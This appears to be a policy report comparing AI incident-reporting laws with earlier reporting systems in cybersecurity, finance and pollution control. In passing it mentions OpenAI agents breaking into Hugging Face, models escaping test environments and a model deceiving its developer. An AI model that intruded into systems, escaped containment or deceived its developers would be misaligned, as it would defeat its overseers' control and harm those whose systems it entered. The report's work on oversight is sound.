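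| First known use in a decision | None public | None yet | None yet | October 2026, formal requests for information |

California was the fastest. SB 53 took effect on the state's usual start date for new statutes, and companies didn't have to wait for an agency to write rules. Public reporting will take much longer. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date for the first public summary of incidents and the Attorney General's first report on whistleblower disclosures, 15 months after the governor signed the act. Incidents accumulate for 12 of those months. That delay is reasonable for annual statistics, but urgent information has to go through the confidential reports, and no public record shows an official using one in a decision.

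New York spent its first six months negotiating. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *The new frontier* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it in March. The delay had a benefit because the amendment spared companies a second set of definitions. The state can use the rest of 2026 to set up its new office.

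In an analysis that runs through June 2026, CSIS described the Illinois bill as recently approved, so the bill's framework and audit duties will begin at least 18 months after approval. The extra time makes sense for the audit but less sense for the framework, because large developers have had to publish one in California since January 2026.

The EU phased in oversight over two years. Companies had a year to prepare for their duties, during which the code of practice appeared, and then another year before the Commission could enforce them. During that second year, on 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 22 days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, 26 months after the Act entered into force.

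### A cybersecurity law still waiting after four years

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) has had the longest delay of any comparable American system. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) traces the law to concerns, after two attacks, that voluntary reporting had left the government uninformed about cyberattacks. In December 2020 the Department of Homeland Security warned agencies about hackers who had got into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, perhaps as early as January 2019. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers had received a compromised update, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company and disrupted fuel deliveries across much of the south-eastern United States.

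President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which organisations and incidents the law covers, and nobody has to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress allowed two years for a proposed rule and 18 months more for the final one, so even on schedule the rule would have taken three and a half years.

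CISA spent most of the first two years consulting. According to its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, from September 2022 it asked for written comments, held ten public meetings around the country and ran online sessions for each of the 16 sectors the law covers. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover 316,244 organisations. The agency expected them to send 210,525 reports by 2033, at a total cost of $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 a report. Government would pay $1.2 billion of the total. The largest cost to industry would be working out what the rule required.

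| Step | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | By 15 March 2024 | Published 4 April 2024 |
| Public comments close | 3 June 2024 | Extended to 3 July 2024 |
| Final rule | About 4 October 2025 | Postponed to May 2026, then to September 2026 |
| White House review | None specified | Began 1 October 2026 |
| Duties begin | Early 2026 | No date |

The rule was still pending at the White House on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By then almost 56 months had passed since the president signed the law, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The government has not published the final text, so companies still can't tell how far it differs from the 2024 proposal. White House review can take up to 90 days, so this one could run to the end of December. The law firm Venable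 (2024) noted that CISA planned to leave a few months between publishing the rule and putting it into effect. If CISA keeps to that plan, the duties would begin around spring 2027, five years after the law was signed.

Several things slowed the rule down. The proposal covered almost every organisation larger than a small business in the 16 sectors, and it drew hundreds of comments. At public meetings in June 2026, many speakers asked CISA to drop the size test, and several warned that its definition of an incident would bring the agency too many low-value reports (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

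Overlap with older rules caused more trouble. More than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents already existed. CIRCIA excuses a company that has sent a "substantially similar" report to another agency if that agency has agreed to share it with CISA, but the 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. About 72,000 defence contractors, the largest sector-based group the rule would cover, already report to the Pentagon, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

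A government shutdown then delayed the work by some months. CISA had scheduled public meetings for March and early April 2026, but postponed them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, as PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* explains. The shutdown can't account for most of the delay, because CISA was already four months past its legal deadline when it announced the meetings in February. The agency was also short of staff, and in September it still had hundreds of critical vacancies to fill, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

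An AI law would avoid some of this because it would cover perhaps fifteen companies, all of which an agency could consult in a week, and would overlap with fewer existing rules. CIRCIA is therefore a poor guide to how many years an AI rule would take, but it shows the danger of leaving the central definitions to an agency. Legislators who can't agree on what counts as an AI incident may be tempted to leave that definition to an agency too. The 18 months in the SAFE draft is also the time Congress gave CISA for its last step, on which CISA had spent 31 months by November.

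### The delay measured in AI progress

METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time, a measure introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over the 18 months before most of SAFE would apply:

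18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings

2⁵ = 32

Public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. A 32-fold increase would bring that to 864 hours, or five months of full-time work. Even in the 31 days CAISI took to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, the horizon would grow by about a fifth.

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would change the 32-fold figure to between 23 and 47. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

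It is unclear whether the trend holds outside the test, because METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Officials may therefore have to wait before AI can write their tests for them.

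*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with data OpenAI and Google had released on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied. If horizons for everyday work doubled every nine months, for example, they would grow fourfold over SAFE's 18 months instead of 32-fold.

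There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. In a separate report, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore not last, and extrapolating it over several years soon gives implausible results. Over the 56 months that CIRCIA has taken so far, 27 hours would grow to some 650 years of work.

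These figures do not measure danger, so a model that can finish a task 32 times longer is not 32 times more likely to hurt someone. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours works equally well for strong and weak models. Growth in capability affects tests and capability thresholds more, because even a fourfold increase could make a test useless before any company has to run it.

### Shortening the wait

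Legislators can write the duties into the statute, as California did, which is the main reason SB 53 took three months to apply while CIRCIA has taken more than four years. But any mistakes then go into the statute too. Cal OES can't remove SB 53's injury condition for loss-of-control reports by regulation, for example. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a starting definition that applies at once and letting the agency revise it later. CIRCIA could have required the largest power, water and hospital companies to report from 2022 while CISA worked out what to do about the other 300,000 organisations.

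Using an existing agency or portal saves the months it takes to create an office. Cal OES receives AI reports through California's cybersecurity centre, which already had staff and secure systems. But staff who can handle a hacked hospital may not know what to ask about a model that deceived its developer, and an emergency office has to divide its attention between AI, wildfires and earthquakes. An existing agency also helps little if the law hasn't told it what to collect, as with CISA, which was more than three years old when Congress passed CIRCIA.

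An interim rule lets an agency impose duties first and take comments afterwards, as the Commerce Department did in November with its rule on remote access to chips. Any drafting errors then burden companies until the agency fixes them. Interim rules are also harder to use for domestic reporting, because American agencies must usually publish a proposal and take comments before a rule binds anyone, unless they can show good cause to skip this. Export controls are largely exempt from that requirement. Congress could explicitly authorise an interim AI reporting rule, and could make it expire after a year or two so that the agency had to finish the permanent one.

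Voluntary pilots can start soonest. In January 2023, ten months after CIRCIA became law, CISA used its existing powers to start scanning for systems with weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit and warning the systems' owners. This pilot reached the sixth stage, in a small way, years before the main rule. CISA also accepts voluntary incident reports, and it improved the form in November 2026. But companies can stay out of a voluntary scheme or stop cooperating, as Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly found in September. A pilot that seems to work can also reduce the pressure on an agency to finish the compulsory version.

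These methods can be combined. A federal law signed on 1 July 2027 could require developers to report model escapes and stolen weights through CISA's existing portal from 1 October. An interim rule could add risk summaries in January 2028, and audits could wait until 2029, when more firms would know how to do them. The law could also set a deadline for the last stage by requiring the agency to tell Congress by the end of 2028, before the audits began, which decisions, if any, its reports had informed.

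## What reporting systems in finance and pollution control delivered

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already has a duty like this. Every year it must tell Congress how it has used the data it collects from hedge funds and other private funds, which began filing in 2012. There are also long records of what officials have done with reports in three other areas: swap trading, share trading and toxic pollution. In each case it helps to ask what officials couldn't see before, what they collected, how long that took and what it cost, whether they could use the data, and which decision changed.

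### Private funds after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators knew little about private funds, which mostly take money from institutions and wealthy people. They relied on commercial databases that covered only funds that chose to take part. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, required the SEC to collect the information itself. The act also set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that looks for dangers to the whole financial system, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR), which supplies the council with data and analysis.

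The SEC collects the information through Form PF, a questionnaire it adopted in 2011 with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. Filing began in July 2012, two years after the law. Firms that manage at least $150 million in private funds report each fund's size, borrowing, strategy and types of investor, usually once a year. The largest firms file more often and in more detail. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026), 4,002 firms reported on 54,206 funds in the second quarter of 2025. Private funds had over $16 trillion in net assets.

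Because every firm files the same form through one electronic system, SEC staff can compare funds and spot unusual ones. They contact firms whose figures look wrong, and in 2018 the SEC settled with 13 firms that had repeatedly failed to file. Staff also look for funds whose reported returns or holdings don't fit their strategy, and some of these checks have led to examinations and enforcement investigations. But the staff report doesn't name any of these funds, or any rule that the SEC changed because of the data. Examinations and investigations are mostly confidential, so Congress can't verify much of the benefit. An AI agency with a similar duty could give Congress totals without naming companies, such as how many reports led to a warning or a delayed release.

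The SEC also passes the data to the council through the OFR. The OFR can warn about a risk, but it doesn't supervise funds, so a regulator has to act on the warning. The SEC began publishing quarterly statistics in October 2015, more than three years after the first filings, and the figures are usually at least six months old when they appear. They are recent enough for following trends in borrowing, but too old to help with a fund that could collapse within a week. In 2023 the SEC added a requirement that large hedge funds file reports after certain events, much like incident reports in AI.

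In 2024, more than a decade after filing began, the two regulators adopted further changes in *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2024), partly to improve data quality. They have postponed the compliance date several times, most recently to July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained that earlier amendments had burdened firms "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data". The staff report's lack of concrete results gives this complaint some support, though firms haven't yet had to comply with the 2024 amendments.

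In April 2026 the SEC (2026) and the CFTC proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. The regulators estimate that the share of advisers who must file would fall from 70% to 40%, while the share of private fund assets covered would fall only from 96% to 94%, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026):

(70 − 40) ÷ 70 ≈ 43% of filers would drop out

(96 − 94) ÷ 96 ≈ 2% of reported assets would drop out

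If these estimates are right, regulators have spent years collecting forms from many firms that hardly affect the totals.

### Swap records that staff could not search

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example fixed interest for variable interest. Before 2008 banks mostly arranged swaps privately, and regulators couldn't see risks building up. Dodd-Frank required traders to report every swap to a swap data repository, a company that stores the records. The CFTC was supposed to use these records to find positions large enough to destabilise markets.

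Reporting began around the start of 2013, and by March a CFTC commissioner was calling the data unusable. O'Malia (2013), in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, told a securities-industry audience that staff couldn't find the "London Whale" in the files. This was the nickname of a JPMorgan Chase trader whose credit derivatives had lost the bank more than $6 billion the year before. Since the loss happened before reporting began, O'Malia may have meant that staff would miss a similar position, not that they had searched for those exact trades.

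The commission had told companies what to report without specifying a format. More than 70 dealers each used their own, and the rules required over 1,000 fields for each swap, many of which arrived empty. An analyst who wanted to compare all the dealers could have faced:

70 formats × 1,000 fields = 70,000 definitions to match

The CFTC was receiving only thousands of swaps a day, but its programs crashed when staff tried to load them.

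A year later, staff still searched largely by hand. They had to visit each repository's website, request a report and scroll through more than 200 columns for each swap, according to *Disruptive Data* (O'Malia, 2014). Two economists worked full time to produce the commission's weekly summary of the market.

The summary did give useful totals. Slides in *Swap and Trade Repositories* (O'Malia, 2014) put outstanding interest-rate swaps at about $330 trillion in early December 2013. About 61% had gone through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and pays if one of them fails. Another table in the slides gives $660 trillion for the same week, apparently because it counts each swap twice, once for each party. The CFTC could describe the size of the market but still couldn't measure how much risk the most important banks were carrying.

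O'Malia chaired the commission's technology committee and was arguing for more investment in computers, so he had a reason to dwell on the failure. But the commission's own fixes support his account. In August 2013 its staff issued guidance on 30 standard data elements for one type of swap, with three more batches of about 30 to follow. O'Malia argued that the commission should have settled such standards before collecting any data. He also wanted it to better measure the cost of reporting, which suggests that the commission didn't know whether the data were worth the cost.

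### Codes for companies, products and trades

Regulators made faster progress on identifying companies. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, nobody could quickly add up what other firms stood to lose through its many subsidiaries. A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that a company uses in every market and country, so an analyst can collect all its trades even if banks record its name differently. International committees made recommendations for the code in January 2012. By March 2014 the CFTC was using an interim version, and O'Malia reported that the global system was making good progress.

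The code identifies the parties to a trade but not what they traded. In March 2014 a CFTC group had only just met to work on codes for types of swap, and regulators had no common international code for individual trades. An analyst could find a bank's trades but might count one twice if two parties had reported it to different repositories.

An AI agency would need similar codes:

| Code in finance | What it lets an analyst do | Equivalent for AI |
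|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier | Collect one company's records | Code for a developer and each subsidiary |
| Product identifier | Group contracts of the same type | Code for each version of a model |
| Transaction identifier | Spot two records of one trade | Incident number shared between agencies |

There are perhaps fifteen developers, so an agency could assign all these codes in a few weeks. Adding them after several states had built separate databases would take much longer.

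### A record of every share order

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Trading records were scattered among many exchanges and brokers, and the SEC and CFTC took almost five months to publish a full explanation. The SEC then ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database for tracking orders and trades in American shares and options. It approved the plan for the database in November 2016, six and a half years after the crash.

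The exchanges had spent over $500 million on building the system by September 2025, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. Its running costs also far exceeded the forecast. In 2016 the estimate was $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) put the year's expenses at $147 million:

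248 ÷ 55.8 ≈ 4.4 times the forecast

147 ÷ 55.8 ≈ 2.6 times the forecast

The operator has also had trouble paying for the system. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and an industry group challenged the funding plan, and a federal court invalidated it in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The court put its decision on hold while the SEC analysed the economic effects. The operator planned to take about $132 million of its 2026 spending from reserves, which would leave less than two months' expenses in reserve. Critics also worry about privacy, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public how to overhaul the system.

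The audit trail lets regulators trace orders across markets, which they couldn't easily do in 2010, but its cost shows that visibility can be expensive. Reports from a few AI developers would cost far less because they consist of documents and summaries. Collecting every log from every AI agent would be closer to building the audit trail. A government could avoid most of that cost by requiring developers to keep the logs and hand over the relevant ones after an incident.

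### Disclosure without limits on pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a test of whether disclosure can change companies' behaviour when the disclosure law itself sets no limits. Before 1987 nobody tracked toxic emissions across the United States. A disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had alarmed the public (*When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?*, The Regulatory Review), and in 1986 Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies. At the last minute it added a section requiring factories to disclose their routine toxic releases. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest. Disclosure seemed weak to them compared with limits backed by penalties.

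Each factory with at least ten full-time employees had to report once a year on every listed chemical it handled above a set amount. The first reports covered 1987. Congress let companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them, to keep costs down.

The first totals were much higher than expected. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and industry called the figure paranoid. The companies' reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much. Graham and Miller write that the early figures strengthened the case for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required new controls on toxic air pollution. Of these systems, the TRI is the clearest public example of reports influencing a major decision. It also supports critics who expect reporting to lead to restrictions, at least when the reports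 are alarming.

Reported releases fell 46% between 1988 and 1999. The fall was 37% over the first five years, 10% over the next five and 4% in the last:

0.63 × 0.90 × 0.96 ≈ 0.54 of the 1988 level

So about four-fifths of the fall had happened by 1993.

### How much of the fall was real

Some of the reductions happened only on paper. A factory could count an activity as recycling one year and reclassify it the next as "in-process recovery", which it didn't have to report. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to such changes. This finding doesn't justify halving the 46%, because the study covered only a few years and measured all waste, most of which factories recycled or treated. Changes on paper could also raise the figures, as in 1994, when new estimating methods increased some paper mills' reported methanol emissions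 tenfold. The Hampshire Research Institute investigated the reductions in a telephone survey, described in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), but it still had to rely on what the factories told it.

The EPA did little to check the figures at first. According to Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, it had no quality assurance until the 1996 reports, and later surveys covered only about 50 plants. Chemical levels at government air monitors didn't always fall as much as the reported emissions. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that factories' lead figures had become more accurate. They tested the figures against Benford's law, which says that about 30% of the numbers in many large datasets begin with 1. Errors or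 made-up figures can disturb this pattern.

Large errors in reported data can still go unnoticed. The EPA's website listed dangerous emissions in Portland, but the listing led to no public outcry or enforcement. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate, who found that the emissions weren't real. Apparently nobody would have acted on them if they had been.

Real reductions could also have causes other than disclosure. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the total fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. Researchers can't easily estimate what would have happened without the TRI, because no national figures exist for the years before 1987 and, as *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out, none exist for factories that don't have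 to report.

Bui avoided part of this problem by studying oil refineries, which use stable technology and have few ways to switch to unlisted chemicals. Bui linked each refinery's reports to census data on its output and its spending on pollution control, then compared refineries under stricter and looser rules. Refineries had become substantially cleaner, but their toxic emissions fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, so a large part of the improvement was a side effect of conventional regulation.

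Bui also questioned the evidence that investors had punished polluters. Earlier studies had found that the shares of dirtier companies fell when the EPA published the data. But the EPA published every company's data on the same day. If oil prices also dropped that day, 50 oil companies' shares might fall together, and a study that treated them as 50 independent cases would exaggerate the evidence. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' shares.

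Direct limits on toxic emissions also worked in some industries. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) examines five of the EPA's most expensive rules from 1995 to 2000. Printing plants and paper mills made important cuts after the EPA published the final rules but before the rules took effect. These rules can't easily explain the large fall before 1993, although some companies may have started preparing when Congress passed the 1990 amendments.

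Disclosure seems to have helped most where state governments used the data. Bui found lower toxic emissions relative to output at refineries in states with their own reduction goals. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that states did little to reduce health risks by publishing the raw data, but did reduce them by turning the data into reports and analysis. A third approach was to require factories to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on about 31,000 plants to study 14 states that adopted such rules in the 1990s, and found a measurable improvement.

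The TRI is still running. According to the EPA, 21,669 facilities reported releasing 3.3 billion pounds of chemicals for 2023, 21% less than ten years earlier. But when the analysis came out in August 2025, Borst (2025), in *EPA*, reported that releases had risen about 10% since 2021. These totals aren't comparable with those from the 1990s, because the EPA has added chemicals and industries.

### What made the data useful

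The TRI figures were rough and often wrong, but they influenced a major law, while the CFTC could do little with far more detailed data. One reason is that lawmakers could understand a single national total, and it was so far from the earlier estimate that even a large error wouldn't have changed the conclusion. To find a dangerous trader, the CFTC had to combine thousands of precise records, and inconsistent formats prevented it from doing so.

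An AI agency should therefore decide what it wants to learn before it designs a form. For example, to calculate how often models escape their test environments, it needs to count test runs as well as escapes. But trying to perfect every definition first can delay reporting, as the four-year wait for CIRCIA's cybersecurity rule shows. The agency could start with a short form and add a field only when an analyst can name the decision it would help with.

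Someone also has to analyse the reports, but this need not be expensive. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that combined TRI data with other public databases. People could enter their postcode, see nearby polluters and send a ready-written message to a company's president. The site initially cost about $450,000, less than a thousandth of what the exchanges spent building the audit trail. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to cut pollution further.

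Public pressure can't replace a regulator's power to follow up. Bui and Kapon (2012), in *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior*, found that factories changed their releases in response to filing fees and penalties for not reporting, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. A fine for hiding an AI model's escape would likewise deter developers mainly if officials could discover the escape another way.

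### Which lessons carry over to AI

Chemicals offer a warning about AI's lack of an agreed unit of risk. The TRI counted pounds, whatever the chemical's toxicity. Suppose a factory replaces 100,000 pounds of a mild chemical with 10,000 pounds of one that is 50 times as toxic per pound:

Reported releases: 100,000 → 10,000 pounds, a 90% fall

Toxicity-weighted releases: 100,000 × 1 = 100,000 → 10,000 × 50 = 500,000, a fivefold rise

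The factory would drop down the list of top polluters while becoming more dangerous. Training compute has the same weakness as a measure. Toxicologists can at least estimate how harmful a chemical is per pound, but there is no accepted way to convert a model's hacking skill and its knowledge of biology into the same unit. An AI agency should therefore publish separate measures instead of a single ranking. A ranking would encourage developers to improve their numbers on whatever it counts. For example, a developer at the top of a list of escapes might start classifying escapes as planned parts of its tests.

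The small number of AI developers helps in some ways. An official who finds a report confusing can phone the company, and officials can handle a few dozen reports a year without the software that the CFTC lacked. But the SEC can spot a strange hedge fund because it can compare it with thousands of others. With five frontier developers, officials can't tell what is normal, so they would have to compare each developer with its own past reports and with the government's tests. The SEC also protects firms' secrets by publishing totals for thousands of funds, whereas a total for five AI developers could reveal a good deal about the largest one.

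Finance is a poor guide to whether small AI developers should be exempt. Raising the Form PF threshold would lose only 2% of reported assets, and a fund's assets give some indication of how much damage its failure could do. But a small AI developer with an unusual model might matter more than several large ones. The TRI is a better guide. The EPA extended it to other industries in 1998, and the next year 108 metal mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, compared with 2.3 billion from about 20,700 factories in the original industries. Most of the mines' releases were metals in waste left on land, so the risk may have been smaller than the weight suggests, but the inventory had left out the largest source for a decade. The AI equivalent could be a laboratory with no revenue that keeps its models in-house.

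The state rules that made factories set their own goals may be the closest precedent for the safety frameworks California requires, and the improvement at those plants is encouraging. But a factory manager could check each year whether releases of a particular chemical had fallen, while a developer that promises to manage catastrophic risk has no comparable figure.

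## Surviving a change of government

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory by statute, and it has run for almost forty years under presidents of both parties. The first federal reporting scheme for AI lasted less than 15 months. President Biden created it on 30 October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which any later president could revoke. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

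### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), the duty covered companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models or showed an intent to do so, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Developers had to keep the government informed about:

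- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

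The order's starting thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for most models, 10²³ for biological ones and 10²⁰ operations a second for clusters. A cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. The department could change all these figures.

Biden's authority for the order came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Lawfare, a legal website, notes that the order used the act's power to gather information, not its stronger power to direct what companies produce. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, still thought the order stretched the act beyond its purpose. Because the act concerns military supply, the department gave defence reasons for its questions, such as helping it decide whether the government needed to stimulate the development of models for defence. A law written for AI could have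 given safety as the reason and avoided this argument.

### What companies reported

The department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers now had to share vital information, especially safety test results. Major developers and computing providers had sent initial responses by September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

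Little else is public, because the government didn't publish the answers. The Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Companies needed that protection, but it also meant that when critics attacked the order, its supporters couldn't cite any danger the reports had revealed.

The rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have turned the survey into a permanent system. Companies would have filed on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each time covering the next six months. So a company planning to start a training run on 1 September would have had to tell the department by 15 April. If the department had sent its questions within a week, it would have had the answers by late May. It could then have asked for clarification, due within seven days, and still had about three months before training began. None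 of the state laws gives officials this much warning.

The questions would have covered the subjects listed in the order, plus anything else relevant to a model's safety or to national security. The proposal in the Federal Register also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the connection speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second but dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. Dropping that requirement would have made it harder for companies to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings.

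Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, but the department didn't finish the rule in the 101 days before Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later, he ordered agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under it that conflicted with the new policy, and to grant exemptions in the meantime, according to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. A tracking site's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists no final rule.

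The rule might not have survived even if the department had finished it. If it had taken effect by the end of 2024, companies would have filed once, five days before the order was revoked. The rule could have stayed in force after that, because the Defense Production Act would still have authorised it. But a simple majority in each house of Congress can cancel a rule issued late in the previous presidency, if the new president agrees. The department could also have stopped enforcing the rule.

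Even under an administration that supported it, the rule would have temporarily lost its legal basis in the autumn of 2025, when the Defense Production Act expired. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the act since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. In December 2025 Congress extended the act only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

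### What outlasted the order

Trump's first-day order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate but doesn't mention AI. Reporting on AI therefore ended as part of a much larger political reversal, and the government didn't have to explain what was wrong with the reports.

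The AI Safety Institute, the testing body, survived the revocation of the order because it was part of NIST, an agency that Congress had created. The new administration renamed it CAISI and put it to use. In July 2026, S&P Global reported that Kessler, the undersecretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, had defended a decision about a frontier model by saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the model's risks. When asked who did such assessments, Kessler named CAISI.

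The testing agreements with companies also survived. CSIS notes that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it signed new ones with three more developers in 2026. The agreements were voluntary, so either side could have ended them more easily than Trump ended the compulsory reports. But the companies got help finding flaws in their models and the government got early access, so neither had a strong reason to stop.

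The threshold of 10²⁶ operations moved into state law. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in state bills to Biden's order, and California enacted SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked the order. The figure was convenient for legislators because developers already knew it and it covered very few of them.

The states did not copy the lower threshold for biological models, the notice before training or the reports on clusters. California's vetoed SB 1047 helps explain why states were cautious about regulating computing. The bill would have required cloud providers to monitor customers' AI development, which raised fears about surveillance and the sharing of business secrets (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025). Later state bills concentrated on what developers disclose about their own models.

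The federal government soon wanted some of the lost information back. In June 2026, less than 17 months after the revocation, Trump signed the order asking developers for early access to their most capable models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets the order as an attempt to gain visibility without a formal approval process. If the quarterly rule had been in effect since January 2025, officials would already have had six rounds of filings.

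### Ranking the legal foundations

A reporting system can rest on several kinds of legal authority. They appear here from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Foundation | Who can undo it | How quickly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Any company, or the government | At once | White House accord of September 2026 |
| Executive order | The president | At once | Executive Order 14110 |
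| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Months to repeal, but a day to stop enforcing | AI Diffusion Rule |
| Statute | The legislature or a court | Usually years | California's SB 53 |
| Statute with its own funding | The legislature or a court; a yearly budget cut is not enough | Usually years | New York's RAISE Act |

An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals a rule, but it can make the rule ineffective much sooner by not enforcing it. Most duties under the AI Diffusion Rule were due to start on 15 May 2025, and two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce them. Older export rules stayed in effect, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), so the industry immediately returned to the previous system.

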